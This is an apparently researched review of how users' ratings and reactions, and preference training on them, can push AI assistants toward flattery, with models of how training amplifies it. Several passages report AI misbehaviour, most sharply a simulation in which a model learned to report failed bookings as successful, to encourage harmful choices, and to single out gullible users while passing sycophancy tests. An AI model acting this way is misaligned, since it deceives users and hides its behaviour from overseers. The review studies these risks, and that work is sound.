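Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed plainly irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding, and Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The researchers compared 350 of these ratings, from 50 conversations, with a human's. Opus's ratings matched the human's 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. An error of one level can still matter, because the analysis of thumbs feedback counted moderate cases as flagged but not mild ones.

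The rated interactions ran from October 2024 to November 2025. Flagged conversations of all three kinds received a thumbs-up more often than the 79.8% average, though by no more than about 20 percentage points, since the average is already so high. Sharma, McCain and colleagues report that the pattern was consistent across subjects, so it doesn't seem to arise merely because people rate conversations about relationships more generously than those about code.

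Some of the difference may be due to timing, however. Thumbs-up made up 73 to 76% of ratings in the last three months of 2024 but 81 to 84% from April 2025 onwards. Flagged conversations also became more common during the year, especially after May. If all of them had dated from June to October 2025, their expected approval rate would have been about 83% even if users didn't care about the behaviour. Comparing them with a single average for the whole period could therefore overstate users' preference by around 3 percentage points.

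The researchers also looked for signs that the potential harm had happened. Approval was still above average where users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average where they had acted on the AI's advice or adopted its value judgements in ways that seemed not to be their own. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and then written things like "I should have listened to my own intuition".

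This exception is consistent with people pressing the button before they know how the advice will turn out. But the method partly explains it, because the classifier looked for expressions of regret, among other signs, and people who say they regret something tend to rate it badly. The result for value judgements is especially uncertain because the researchers found no real example on which to check that classifier. The classifier also could not detect regret in users who acted on the advice and never came back, and any thumbs-up they had already given would still count as approval.

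A thumbs-up on a flagged conversation may reward something other than flattery. A user who calls a partner abusive may be right, and someone who asks for a script may be too upset to write one. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, which may have included good advice. Like most people who give thumbs ratings, these users had no alternative answer for comparison.

### A preference model on invented conversations

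Sharma, McCain and colleagues separately tested whether a preference model, also called a reward model, gave higher scores to the kind of replies users seemed to prefer. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that ended by inviting a disempowering reply, such as with a user asking the AI to confirm a suspicion. They kept the 360 conversations most likely to produce such a reply.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers scored them. The researchers selected the highest-scoring reply from groups of increasing size. The share of disempowering replies among those selected changed little as the groups grew, which suggests that the preference model didn't score them much higher or lower than other replies.

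The preference model was therefore close to neutral on these conversations, while users' thumbs ratings had leaned towards approval. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the preference model was tested on invented conversations designed to provoke bad replies, while the thumbs ratings came from real ones. They do suggest that users can approve of such conversations without the developer's preference model strongly rewarding them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues warn that training preference models on thumbs ratings could create an incentive for such conversations.

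Some of the replies labelled disempowering were fairly reasonable. In one example, a tired user who has a deadline and hasn't eaten lunch asks the AI to decide what they should do. One reply tells them to eat, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. The other gives similar advice but adds that the user knows their own situation best. The researchers' AI grader labelled the first reply disempowering, and the preference model scored it 0.84, much higher than the second reply's −0.14. The researchers also found that the grader sometimes labelled replies differently when there was no apparent difference between them.

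### Training on hearts

Han and colleagues at Meta reported in more detail than OpenAI what happened when they trained on users' reactions. They chose hearts partly because hearts were associated with continued use. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user would still be active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. People who already like an assistant may both react to it and come back, so these associations don't show that earning more hearts would keep people using it.

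The researchers trained a reward model on a million messages to predict which would receive a heart. They read through the messages with hearts and found that these tended to be encouraging, to close a conversation warmly, or to give facts that seemed correct. The model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and they concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

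The team then trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight given to hearts. All three used rewards for helpfulness and safety, weighted 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
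| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Hearts were so rare that the 28% gain raised them only from 100 to about 128 per 100,000 messages. The increase was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, and the assistant's tone became noticeably more cheerful.

The helpfulness score came from a reward model trained on expert annotators' choices. As the assistant earned more hearts from users, its helpfulness score fell. Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness generally went together, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that users and annotators want different things. They attribute it to the limits of training, since training for hearts leaves less room to improve everything else. The rate of unsafe answers on a set of test prompts also rose, from 11.4% to about 12.8% in both versions trained on hearts. Users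 seldom put a heart on a refusal, even when refusing is right.

Goodbyes increased because users were more likely to give hearts at the end of a chat, which could be simple politeness rather than vanity. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The aggressive version learned to say goodbye for no reason, and it answered one user's gibberish with a string of farewells. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

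Han and colleagues measured how positive the assistant's tone was, but not whether the assistant agreed with users who were wrong, so a writer might have received the same criticism in warmer words. Still, a reward that rises with warmth and barely depends on whether the answer is true does not favor frank answers over admiring ones.

They also tested whether training works less well when each user sees only one answer. They took Anthropic's helpfulness data, removed one answer from every pair, and labelled the remaining answers as accepted or rejected. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate than one trained on the full pairs. Having no second answer to compare may therefore make little difference if every answer has a label. Every answer had one in this test because paid workers had judged every pair, but hearts leave some answers unlabelled.

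### More cautious uses in 2026

By March 2026 Meta was describing a smaller role for users' reactions in another product, the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the main reward came from trained annotators' choices. Models that predicted users' reactions had a supporting role because the reactions remained noisy even after extensive filtering.

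The team experimented with hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback, and whether the user sent another message within ten minutes. It used only thumbs-up and continued conversation in the end, and only to select good replies as training examples. Nie and colleagues say that using such signals directly as rewards in reinforcement learning is an open research question.

Continued conversation, used as a measure of success, has nearly the opposite bias to hearts. People often give hearts when they are leaving, so training on hearts encourages farewells, whereas training an assistant to keep people talking would discourage them. It would also count a conversation as a failure if an author read a good criticism and left at once to rewrite the opening, but as a success if the author stayed to hear more about how moving the story is.

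Giving annotators the main role doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to flatter. Meta's annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, both in other people's conversations and in their own chats with the characters. An annotator with nothing at stake might choose a flattering reply because they expect the user to enjoy it. Over fifteen versions of the model, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%. As with the hearts, this measures tone, so the replies may not have become more flattering.

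Users' feedback can also be right when an outside judge is wrong. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had AI models revise their answers with and without feedback from users' conversations. They used both natural conversations and artificial ones with known correct results. Revisions made with the feedback fixed the problem significantly more often. But when the fix was possible only with the feedback, AI judges often failed to recognise the corrected answer and preferred the worse one. A developer relying on those judges would have concluded that the feedback was of little use.

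If the frank answer has misread who is speaking on the story's last page, the author can give the assistant a correction by typing a reply, but not by clicking thumbs-down.

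## What changes when owners and outsiders judge the same thing

To measure how ownership affects judgment, researchers need an owner and an outsider to judge the same thing. They have done this with search results, social media posts and peer reviews, but apparently not yet with flattering answers from an AI assistant.

Owners have better information than outsiders, and they also have a stake in the verdict. The effects of the two are easiest to separate where one is missing. Search results come close to this, because the owner has the information but seldom has a stake.

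### Searchers judging their own searches

In *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, Chouldechova and Mease (2013) asked paid US assessors to look through their own Google histories and pick a query they had typed for personal reasons. This produced 23,530 queries over 19 weeks. Chouldechova and Mease then ran six experiments in which assessors saw a query with two sets of ten results side by side and picked the set they would prefer if they had issued the query. Each query went to its owner and to five other assessors chosen at random. The screen didn't show owners that a query was theirs, though they might remember it.

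In the first five experiments, the researchers made one set worse on purpose. They assumed that Google's ranking is better on average than any reshuffled version. An assessor scored +1 for choosing the better set, 0 for no preference and −1 for choosing the worse set. The table shows how many judgements each group would have needed to establish that the better set really was better.

| Experiment | What made one set worse | Owners | Outsiders | Saving |
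|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google's results 42–50 in place of its results 12–20 | 19 | 24 | 21% |
| 2 | Two results near the top swapped with two lower down | 191 | 322 | 41% |
| 3 | Results 11 and 12 moved up to second and third place | 60 | 60 | 0% |
| 4 | Result 21 inserted in fifth place, in a list made mostly of results 12–20 | 1,381 | 1,545 | 11% |
| 5 | Results for the same query without its third word | 24 | 43 | 44% |

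Owners had higher average scores in all five experiments, but the difference was statistically significant only in Experiments 1, 2 and 5. It was also small, between 0.003 and 0.049 on a scale from −1 to +1. The savings look larger because of how the required number of judgements depends on the average score:

n > (1.96 × s / m)²

Here m is the average and s the standard deviation of the scores. Since m is squared, a slight gain in accuracy saves many judgements when the two sets are hard to tell apart. If owners raised m from 0.10 to 0.14 and s stayed the same, they would need about half as many judgements.

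Owners had already seen Google's results for their queries, so they might have recognised the better set instead of judging it. To prevent this, Chouldechova and Mease designed Experiment 1 so that, apart from the top result, neither set resembled the first page Google would have shown. Owners still did better than outsiders. In Experiment 3 the better set was Google's actual top ten, yet owners had almost no advantage, so memory probably didn't help them much.

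In Experiment 1, outsiders chose the worse set of results about as rarely as owners did, but more often had no preference. In Experiment 5, they were about as decisive as owners but more often wrong. For one query in that experiment, "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty", the worse results came from a search that left out "Mastercard". Outsiders had to guess whether the missing word mattered because only the owner knew.

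The sixth experiment used a real change that Google was considering, so nobody knew which results were better. Outsiders disliked the change and owners were roughly neutral. Google users' behaviour was also much closer to neutral, which gave the researchers more confidence in the owners' judgments. The researchers couldn't publish the details of the change or the traffic data, so readers can't check this.

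Search results rarely contain judgements of the searcher, and an owner has no stake in whether Google's twelfth result beats its forty-second, so the owners' advantage presumably came from having more information. Chouldechova and Mease had also encouraged assessors to leave out highly personal queries, which would have removed many of the searches where owners did have a stake. Some doubt remains because only 39 to 55% of the queries in each experiment were judged by both the owner and at least one outsider, and owners who came back may have been more careful than those who didn't.

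### When outsiders pick the same winner

An earlier study, Voorhees's *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000), suggested that ownership hardly matters. It used data from TREC, a series of workshops for testing search systems, where the person who writes a search topic also judges which documents are relevant to it. For 48 topics, two other assessors also judged documents, so Voorhees could rank the competing systems using different people's judgements.

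The assessors often disagreed about individual documents, but the rankings of systems barely changed. NIST, the US standards institute where Voorhees worked, reports an average correlation between rankings of 0.938. This is Kendall's tau, which compares systems two at a time, so about 97% of pairs came out in the same order.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Chouldechova and Mease's outsiders also preferred the better set on average in all five experiments, though it took more of their judgements to show this. Voorhees averaged over dozens of topics, enough for many individual disagreements to cancel out.

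The people who wrote TREC's topics may also have had little private information to contribute. Wakeling, Halvey and colleagues (2016) point out in *A Comparison of Primary and Secondary Relevance Judgements for Real-Life Topics* that people who write TREC topics don't necessarily need the information themselves. Those who don't are like the worker who invents a question about introducing a dog to a cat because the job requires a prompt.

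Wakeling and colleagues repeated the comparison with searches people actually wanted to make. Twenty participants, mostly staff and students at the University of Sheffield, each described two searches, one with a single definite answer and one more open. The researchers chose eight participants at random and had five others judge the same documents for their searches. Owners rated their knowledge of their own topics at 5.3 out of 7 on average, while outsiders rated theirs at 2.1. Even so, an outsider agreed with the owner 79% of the time about whether a document was relevant.

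Agreement was higher for searches with a definite answer (84%) than for open ones (75%). Outsiders were almost as confident as the owner when the question was what year the original Vienna State Opera House was completed. The owner of a search about what led to the recession that began in 2008 gave every judgement the maximum confidence of 7, while outsiders averaged 4.6. Feedback on a short story is more like the open question about the recession.

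Wakeling's outsiders also had a description written by each owner, about 86 words long on average, that explained why the owner was searching and what would count as relevant. Annotators of AI answers seldom get this help. Even with it, outsiders sometimes substituted their own idea of what would be useful. One participant approved a document that didn't contain the film release dates the owner had asked for, because they found it interesting and thought it might help anyway.

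Without such a description, agreement can be much lower. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, had search researchers re-judge a newer TREC collection that supplies only the query. Overlap, the number of documents both judges call relevant divided by the number at least one does, was 0.15, compared with 0.61 between Wakeling's owners and outsiders. The studies also differed in their documents and in how finely people graded relevance, so the missing descriptions may explain only part of the difference. Systems again ranked similarly under the old and new judgements, with a correlation of 0.897, although some did much worse under the new ones.

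Collecting more ratings doesn't let an AI developer ignore who owns a prompt, because averaging doesn't remove errors that raters share. Wakeling and colleagues found that a majority vote of five outsiders matched the owner in 79% of cases, no better than one outsider did.

### Reading a writer's feelings

Outsiders do worse when they have to infer a state of mind than when they judge search results, where they can at least see the query. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 American social media users to upload posts they had written in the past year and mark which of 27 emotions each expressed, or "neutral". Six outsiders then labelled each of the 729 posts. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these.

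The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. On average across emotions, outsiders who resembled the author detected 29% of what authors reported feeling, and other outsiders detected 24%. Relief was among the hardest emotions to recognise.

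Annotators who guess from the prompt's tone what the short story's author wants may be just as unreliable. If they often misread the tone, they may reward sympathy that the author finds patronising, or bluntness that comes at a bad time. Neither error depends on whether the annotator enjoys flattery.

Private knowledge doesn't explain the whole gap, however. Li and colleagues gave the same screenshots to five AI models, which detected 50% of the reported emotions. Of the labels the models chose, 38% matched the author's, the same share as for the more similar outsiders, so the models didn't detect more emotions simply by guessing more. The posts therefore contained some evidence that the human outsiders had missed.

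The study treats the author's label as correct, which is reasonable for feelings but still open to question. Authors were labelling posts up to a year old, and some may have had a small stake in the answer, preferring to remember being amused when they had been angry. The author's judgment can't be the standard for the quality of a story, because authors know what they meant to write but not necessarily how well it came out.

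### Authors rating reviews of their own papers

Academic peer review comes closest to the short-story case because authors have both information and a clear stake. Reviewers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, recommend accepting or rejecting papers. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) asked people to rate the quality of reviews from the 2022 conference on a seven-point scale. The raters included the papers' authors, other reviewers of the same papers, the senior reviewers who oversaw them, and experts with no previous involvement. In total, 7,740 people gave 24,638 ratings.

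Authors rated favourable reviews of their papers more highly than unfavourable ones, while the other groups showed no strong tendency to do so. But the favourable reviews might have been better, so the researchers looked for cases where an author had rated two reviews of the same paper, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection. They kept a pair only if the reviews were similar in length and their average ratings from non-authors were within a point of each other.

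In the remaining 418 pairs, authors rated the favourable review 1.41 points higher on average. It received the higher rating in 82% of pairs, counting each tie as half. The ratings didn't affect paper acceptance or what happened to the reviewers, so authors weren't rewarding favourable reviewers or punishing critical ones in any practical sense.

Some of the 1.41 points may still reflect the authors' better information. A hostile reviewer might complain that a paper lacks an experiment that is in its appendix, and the author would spot the mistake. If hostile reviews contain more such mistakes, authors are right to rate them lower, and outsiders who miss the mistakes are too generous. The matching can't correct for this, because it uses the outsiders' ratings as its measure of quality.

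Authors also rated particular qualities of the reviews on five-point scales, which helps a little in explaining their preference. They rated favourable reviewers 1.12 points higher for understanding the paper, a quality on which authors' own knowledge should count most. But they also rated favourable reviews 0.97 points higher for covering all the required aspects. Other reviewers can check coverage nearly as well as the author can, and they had rated the two reviews about equally overall. Private information seems unlikely to explain a gap of nearly a point on coverage, so having a stake probably accounts for a good part of the authors' preference.

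That stake is partly practical, not only vanity. A rejection can delay a career, while an assistant's opinion of a short story has no such effect, so authors may resent a hostile review more than a frank chatbot. As with Cheng and colleagues' real conflicts, the ratings also can't separate self-enhancement from self-verification, since people who submit a paper to NeurIPS usually think it is good enough to accept.

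Outsiders were also biased, in favour of longer reviews. In a randomised experiment, Goldberg and colleagues padded ten reviews with repetition and filler, increasing their average length from 268 words to 755. Each of 458 reviewers who had not handled these papers then rated one review in either its original or padded form. The padded reviews scored 4.29 on average and the originals 3.73. Authors didn't take part, so they might have been just as susceptible. Still, outsiders' ratings can't be treated as the correct standard for judging authors' ratings.

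### Taking part in a conversation

A small study of voice assistants raises the possibility that taking part in a conversation affects how people judge it. Bokkahalli Satish, Teleki and colleagues (2026), in *From Seeing it to Experiencing it*, had 24 people read scripted questions aloud and hear replies chosen in advance. In some exchanges, software changed the participant's voice to one with a different accent or gender. Another 19 people listened to recordings of such exchanges.

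When the reply was harmless, participants speaking through a changed voice rated it about half a point higher than listeners did, on five-point scales for both acceptability and trust. The two groups' ratings didn't differ significantly overall for replies that the researchers considered potentially concerning. The questions were scripted, so they weren't really the participants' own, and the harmless replies didn't flatter anyone. The result may come from the novelty of hearing oneself with another accent. Still, it suggests that comparing an author who chats with an assistant to an outsider who reads the transcript would mix the effects of ownership and participation.

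### The experiment that seems to be missing

No published experiment appears to have had owners and outsiders rate the same flattering and frank answers from an AI. Existing studies each cover part of this comparison. Naveed and Fain asked only people who had discussed their own opinions with the AI. Cheng and colleagues studied both real and imagined conflicts, but the disputes and replies differed between the two.

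Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, studied only outsiders. Across three studies, 877 people read conversations between a chatbot and somebody else and rated the chatbot's behavior. They tended to trust a chatbot more if it seemed enthusiastic, a trait associated with sycophancy, and less if it seemed to be flattering the user or trying to win their favor. Rehani and colleagues suggest that the person being flattered may notice the flattery less, because agreement seems appropriate to someone who thinks they are right. They leave the comparison between users and outsiders to future research.

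Such an experiment could use short stories. Researchers would recruit writers who each have an unpublished story, and editors who don't know the writers would pick out the weak stories. For each weak story, the researchers would prepare an admiring answer and a frank one, matched in length, warmth and detail. The editors would check that the frank answer's criticisms were fair.

Writers and outsiders would have to rate the same AI answer, because assistants give different feedback depending on who they think wrote something. Naveed and Fain found that when a user said they wrote the piece, GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions became more positive in 79.5% of the comparisons that showed a difference. If writers and outsiders each asked the assistant for feedback separately, the writers would probably receive kinder answers to rate.

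Each writer would rate one answer about their own story and one about another participant's story, without knowing anyone else's ratings. Each answer would be randomly assigned to be admiring or frank. Chouldechova and Mease also had everyone act as both owner and outsider, which keeps differences between writers and other people from being mistaken for effects of ownership. But writers may envy each other, so it would be worth adding some outsiders who don't write.

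The design has four cells, author or outsider by admiring or frank, and one number summarises them:

D = (author's rating of admiring − author's rating of frank) − (outsider's rating of admiring − outsider's rating of frank)

D is positive if authors favour the admiring answer more than outsiders do. In the peer-review study, the authors' gap was 1.41 points, and the matching kept the outsiders' gap within a point for every pair. The table shows what different accounts predict when the story is weak and the frank answer is accurate.

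| Account | Author's rating of the admiring answer, compared with an outsider's | Author's rating of the frank answer, compared with an outsider's | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors want their own work praised | higher | lower | positive |
| Authors can tell better which answer fits the story | lower | higher | negative |
| Outsiders are suspicious of flattery | higher | the same | positive |
| Ownership makes no difference | the same | the same | zero |

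The information account predicts a negative D because the author knows, for example, that the slow opening wasn't deliberate. An outsider can't be sure of that and may give the admiring answer the benefit of the doubt. Authors' vanity and outsiders' suspicion both make D positive, but only vanity lowers authors' ratings of the frank answer.

The experiment would need only about 140 writers, each giving two ratings, if ratings on a seven-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.5. That would provide about 70 independent ratings in each cell, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a D of one point.

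A result near zero would be harder to interpret, since the effects of information and stake could cancel out. To separate them, researchers could add a group of outsiders who receive the author's notes on what the story was meant to do, written before the author saw either answer. These outsiders would have much of the author's information without having written the story. Suppose D was 0.4 when comparing authors with ordinary outsiders, but 1.0 when comparing them with outsiders who had the notes. The notes would then have moved outsiders 0.6 points towards the frank answer, and the authors' better information would have partly hidden a one-point preference for admiration.

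Notes can't contain everything an author knows, so a further version could put the same mistake in some admiring answers and some frank ones. The mistake would be one the author is sure to recognise, such as naming the wrong speaker on the last page. An author who cares only about accuracy should take off as many points for it in either kind of answer. If authors read criticism more suspiciously than praise, as Ditto and Lopez's students did with their test results, they will take off more in the frank answers.

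## How ratings from each group shape the trained model

If authors and outsiders rate the same two answers differently, the trained assistant's behavior depends on whose ratings the developer collects and how it combines them. A small calculation with the short story shows how much the mix of ratings can matter.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, named after two statisticians, which turns the difference between two scores into the chance that a rater prefers one option. For the two answers about the weak story, the formula is

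P(admiring answer chosen) = σ(r_admiring − r_frank), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

and each r is an answer's score. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

The effect of the rater's position is easier to see if we split the difference in scores into two parts:

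r_admiring − r_frank = quality gap + flattery bonus

The quality gap is how much better the rater thinks the admiring answer is as feedback, so it is negative when the rater thinks the frank answer is better. The flattery bonus is the extra appeal of the praise itself, and it grows with self-relevance. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Rater | Quality gap | Flattery bonus | Total | Chance of choosing the admiring answer |
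|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | −0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 35% |
| Author | −1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 62% |

These writers think less of the admiring answer as feedback than the outsiders do, because they know the slow opening wasn't deliberate, but they still choose it more often.

The reward model learns only from the choices, so it can't separate the two parts. Experiments on users' own conflicts suggest that the bonus is positive when an answer approves of the rater's conduct, but nobody seems to have estimated it for creative work.

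### Mixing authors and outsiders

Suppose a developer puts both groups' choices into one dataset without recording who made them. The reward model then learns the average preference. If w is the share of ratings that come from authors,

P(admiring answer chosen) = 0.62w + 0.35(1 − w)

The reward model scores the admiring answer higher than the frank one only when authors supply more than about 54% of the ratings.

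A developer can also train a separate reward model on each source and combine the scores in a weighted sum, as Meta did with hearts. Here the author-based score would need a weight of about 55% to change the outcome, so the two methods give nearly the same result. But the developer has to choose the weights, whereas the share of authors in a mixed dataset depends on who happened to rate. Reward models trained on users' reactions can be accurate enough for this choice to matter. Across ten past updates to Meta's assistant, Han and colleagues' reward model predicted rates of hearts that had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rates.

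### How training enlarges a small gap

The developer next trains the assistant to produce answers that score well. With nothing to restrain it, this training would eventually make the assistant give the higher-scoring answer every time, however small its lead. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour, and maximise

average score − c × KL

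KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities of the answers have moved from the old ones, and c sets the price of moving. At the best point, making one answer slightly more likely at the other's expense would gain exactly as much in score as it costs in penalty. This gives

new odds = old odds × e^((r_admiring − r_frank) / c)

where the odds are those of the admiring answer against the frank one. Dividing by a small c makes a small gap in scores large, and the exponential then enlarges it further. The table uses the same invented preferences with c = 0.1. The last column assumes that the assistant originally gave the two answers equally often.

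| Authors' share of ratings | Raters' preference for the admiring answer | Score gap | Odds multiplied by | Assistant gives the admiring answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35% | −0.60 | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| 20% | 41% | −0.37 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 40% | 46% | −0.15 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 60% | 52% | 0.06 | 1.8 | 65% |
| 80% | 57% | 0.28 | 16 | 94% |
| 100% | 62% | 0.50 | 148 | 99% |

When the authors' share rises from 20% to 60%, the raters' average preference for the admiring answer rises by only 11 percentage points, but the assistant goes from almost never giving that answer to giving it about two-thirds of the time. Training can also enlarge a preference for candour. When the authors' share is 20%, raters still choose the admiring answer in two comparisons out of five, but the assistant hardly ever gives it.

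Real training is less extreme than this because it usually stops before the best point and the assistant has far more than two possible answers. The effect also depends heavily on the penalty. With c = 1 instead of 0.1, the odds at 60% would rise by only 6%.

### Flattery on personal prompts only

The calculation so far assumes the same mix of raters for every prompt, but owners' ratings probably cluster on personal prompts. NVIDIA told its annotators to skip many of these, while users of Meta's assistant gave a large share of their heart reactions to personal writing and companionship.

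Suppose that one rating in seven is for a prompt in which someone shares their own work. Prompt owners supply 80% of the ratings on these prompts and 10% on all the others, or 20% of the whole dataset. According to the table, flattery should nearly vanish at that share. But the reward model can recognize these prompts from wording such as "Here's a story I've been working on", even if nobody has recorded who the rater was. If it learns to treat them separately, the odds of admiration on them multiply by 16 while the assistant stays candid elsewhere. A developer who measured sycophancy across all prompts might barely notice the change.

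The separation is unlikely to be this clean, because a reward model also applies what it learns from one kind of prompt to others. Ratings on factual questions may make the trained model somewhat more candid about short stories, and ratings on short stories may make it somewhat warmer when it answers factual questions.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found a more extreme version of this separation in a simulation. They trained a small open model, which already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other AI models. The users discussed personal problems, asked for help with bookings, sought advice on risky decisions or shared political views. When every user rewarded bad answers, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage harmful choices, report failed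 bookings as successful and agree with extreme opinions.

In another version, only 2% of users in the conversations about personal problems rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from background information about their character and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Its scores on standard sycophancy tests didn't change.

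Williams and colleagues also mixed in annotators' ratings from Anthropic's data and PKU-SafeRLHF. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though they improved the model's results on safety tests. This is roughly what one would expect if candid ratings on one kind of prompt do little to correct flattery on another.

The simulation can't show how many real users would reward such answers, because the researchers decided in advance how many simulated users would. They also made the simulated users easy to tell apart, although the result held when they removed the explicit statement that some were gullible.

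Williams and colleagues expect annotators' ratings to be harder to exploit than users'. A model normally has no information about the annotator judging its answer, so training can only favour flattery that works on annotators in general. They note an exception for annotators who talk to the model themselves, as Anthropic's workers did. These annotators may mention their opinions in the prompt, and the model can then learn to agree with whoever is speaking to get better ratings.

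### When biased ratings make a model more sycophantic

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out a general condition for this kind of amplification. They consider prompts in which the user states or implies something false, and divide the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. For training with a KL penalty, they prove that

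change in the share of agreeing answers = p(1 − p)(M_agree − M_correct) / Z

Here p is the share of answers that agreed before training. Each M is the average of e^(score/c) over one group of answers, and Z is the same average over all answers. Since Z is always positive, sycophancy rises exactly when M_agree is larger than M_correct. In the simple case of the story example with 60% authors, the formula gives the same rise from 50% to 65%.

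The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when a model almost always corrects the user, so preference training has little sycophancy to amplify. The factor is largest when the model corrects the user half the time.

The exponential gives the highest-scoring answers the most weight. A few very persuasive agreeing answers can therefore increase sycophancy even if agreeing answers score lower on average. When c is large, training is gentle, so this matters less and comparing the two groups' average scores is enough.

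Shapira and colleagues then relate the average scores to the raters' preferences. For each pair of an agreeing and a correcting answer, they use the log-odds ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the ratings, the reward model favours agreement on average exactly when the average of these log-odds is positive.

This condition is stricter than requiring the agreeing answer to win most comparisons. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in each of nine pairs, but only 2% of the time in a tenth, where agreeing is absurd. The agreeing answer wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet the average log-odds of choosing it are slightly negative. A few cases in which raters firmly reject flattery can offset many in which they mildly prefer it.

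Ratings from a mixture of authors and outsiders generally won't fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, because the two groups have different flattery bonuses. Shapira and colleagues show that their conclusion still holds if the raters' bias is large enough compared with the error in the fit.

They also tested publicly available reward models on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections, and compared the average scores. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As the number of answers to choose from grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. The scores used to sort the questions came from a different model's answers, which makes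 it more impressive that they predicted the direction of the change. But these reward models favoured the correction on most questions, so their training data can't have taught them simply to reward agreement.

### A correction, and a conjecture about authors

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false claim:

penalty = c × ln(M_agree / M_correct), or zero if this is negative

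With 60% authors, the penalty on the admiring answer would equal its lead of 0.06, so the assistant would keep giving the two answers equally often. Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty changes the trained model less than any other way to stop training from increasing sycophancy.

They haven't tested this correction, though they cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a simpler agreement penalty reduced sycophancy. The developer needs some way to detect agreement and to know that the user is wrong, which is feasible for claims about the colour of the sun but much harder for claims about the quality of a story's ending. The correction also only returns the model to where it started, so a model that flattered authors before preference training will continue to do so.

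Shapira and colleagues also propose an "author-coupling conjecture", that models will become more sycophantic when people rate the answers to their own prompts. They reason that a person who holds a mistaken belief will favour answers that agree with it, while independent raters will often not hold that belief.

The conjecture is about beliefs, but the same reasoning could apply to an author's opinion of their own story. This reasoning leaves out what owners know. If the authors' flattery bonus were 0.3 instead of 1.5, their better judgement of quality would outweigh it, and they would choose the admiring answer 33% of the time, slightly less often than the outsiders. The conjecture therefore holds only where the owner's stake affects ratings more than the owner's knowledge does, and nobody has yet trained two models to test it.

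### Sycophancy before preference training

These calculations assume a model with no initial leaning towards flattery or candour. Yang and colleagues challenge that assumption. They studied three small models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy from each stage of training.

They used three tests. In the factual test, a model answers a mathematical or medical question correctly, and a user then argues for a wrong answer. The score is how often the model switches to a wrong answer. In the opinion test, users describe themselves and their views, then ask the model which of two positions it supports. The score is how often it picks the position that matches the user's views, so 50% would be neutral. The social test is ELEPHANT, Cheng and colleagues' measure of how much answers protect a user's self-image. All scores are percentages, and higher scores mean more sycophancy.

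| Test | Model | Raw text only | After example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Factual | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Factual | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
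| Social | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |
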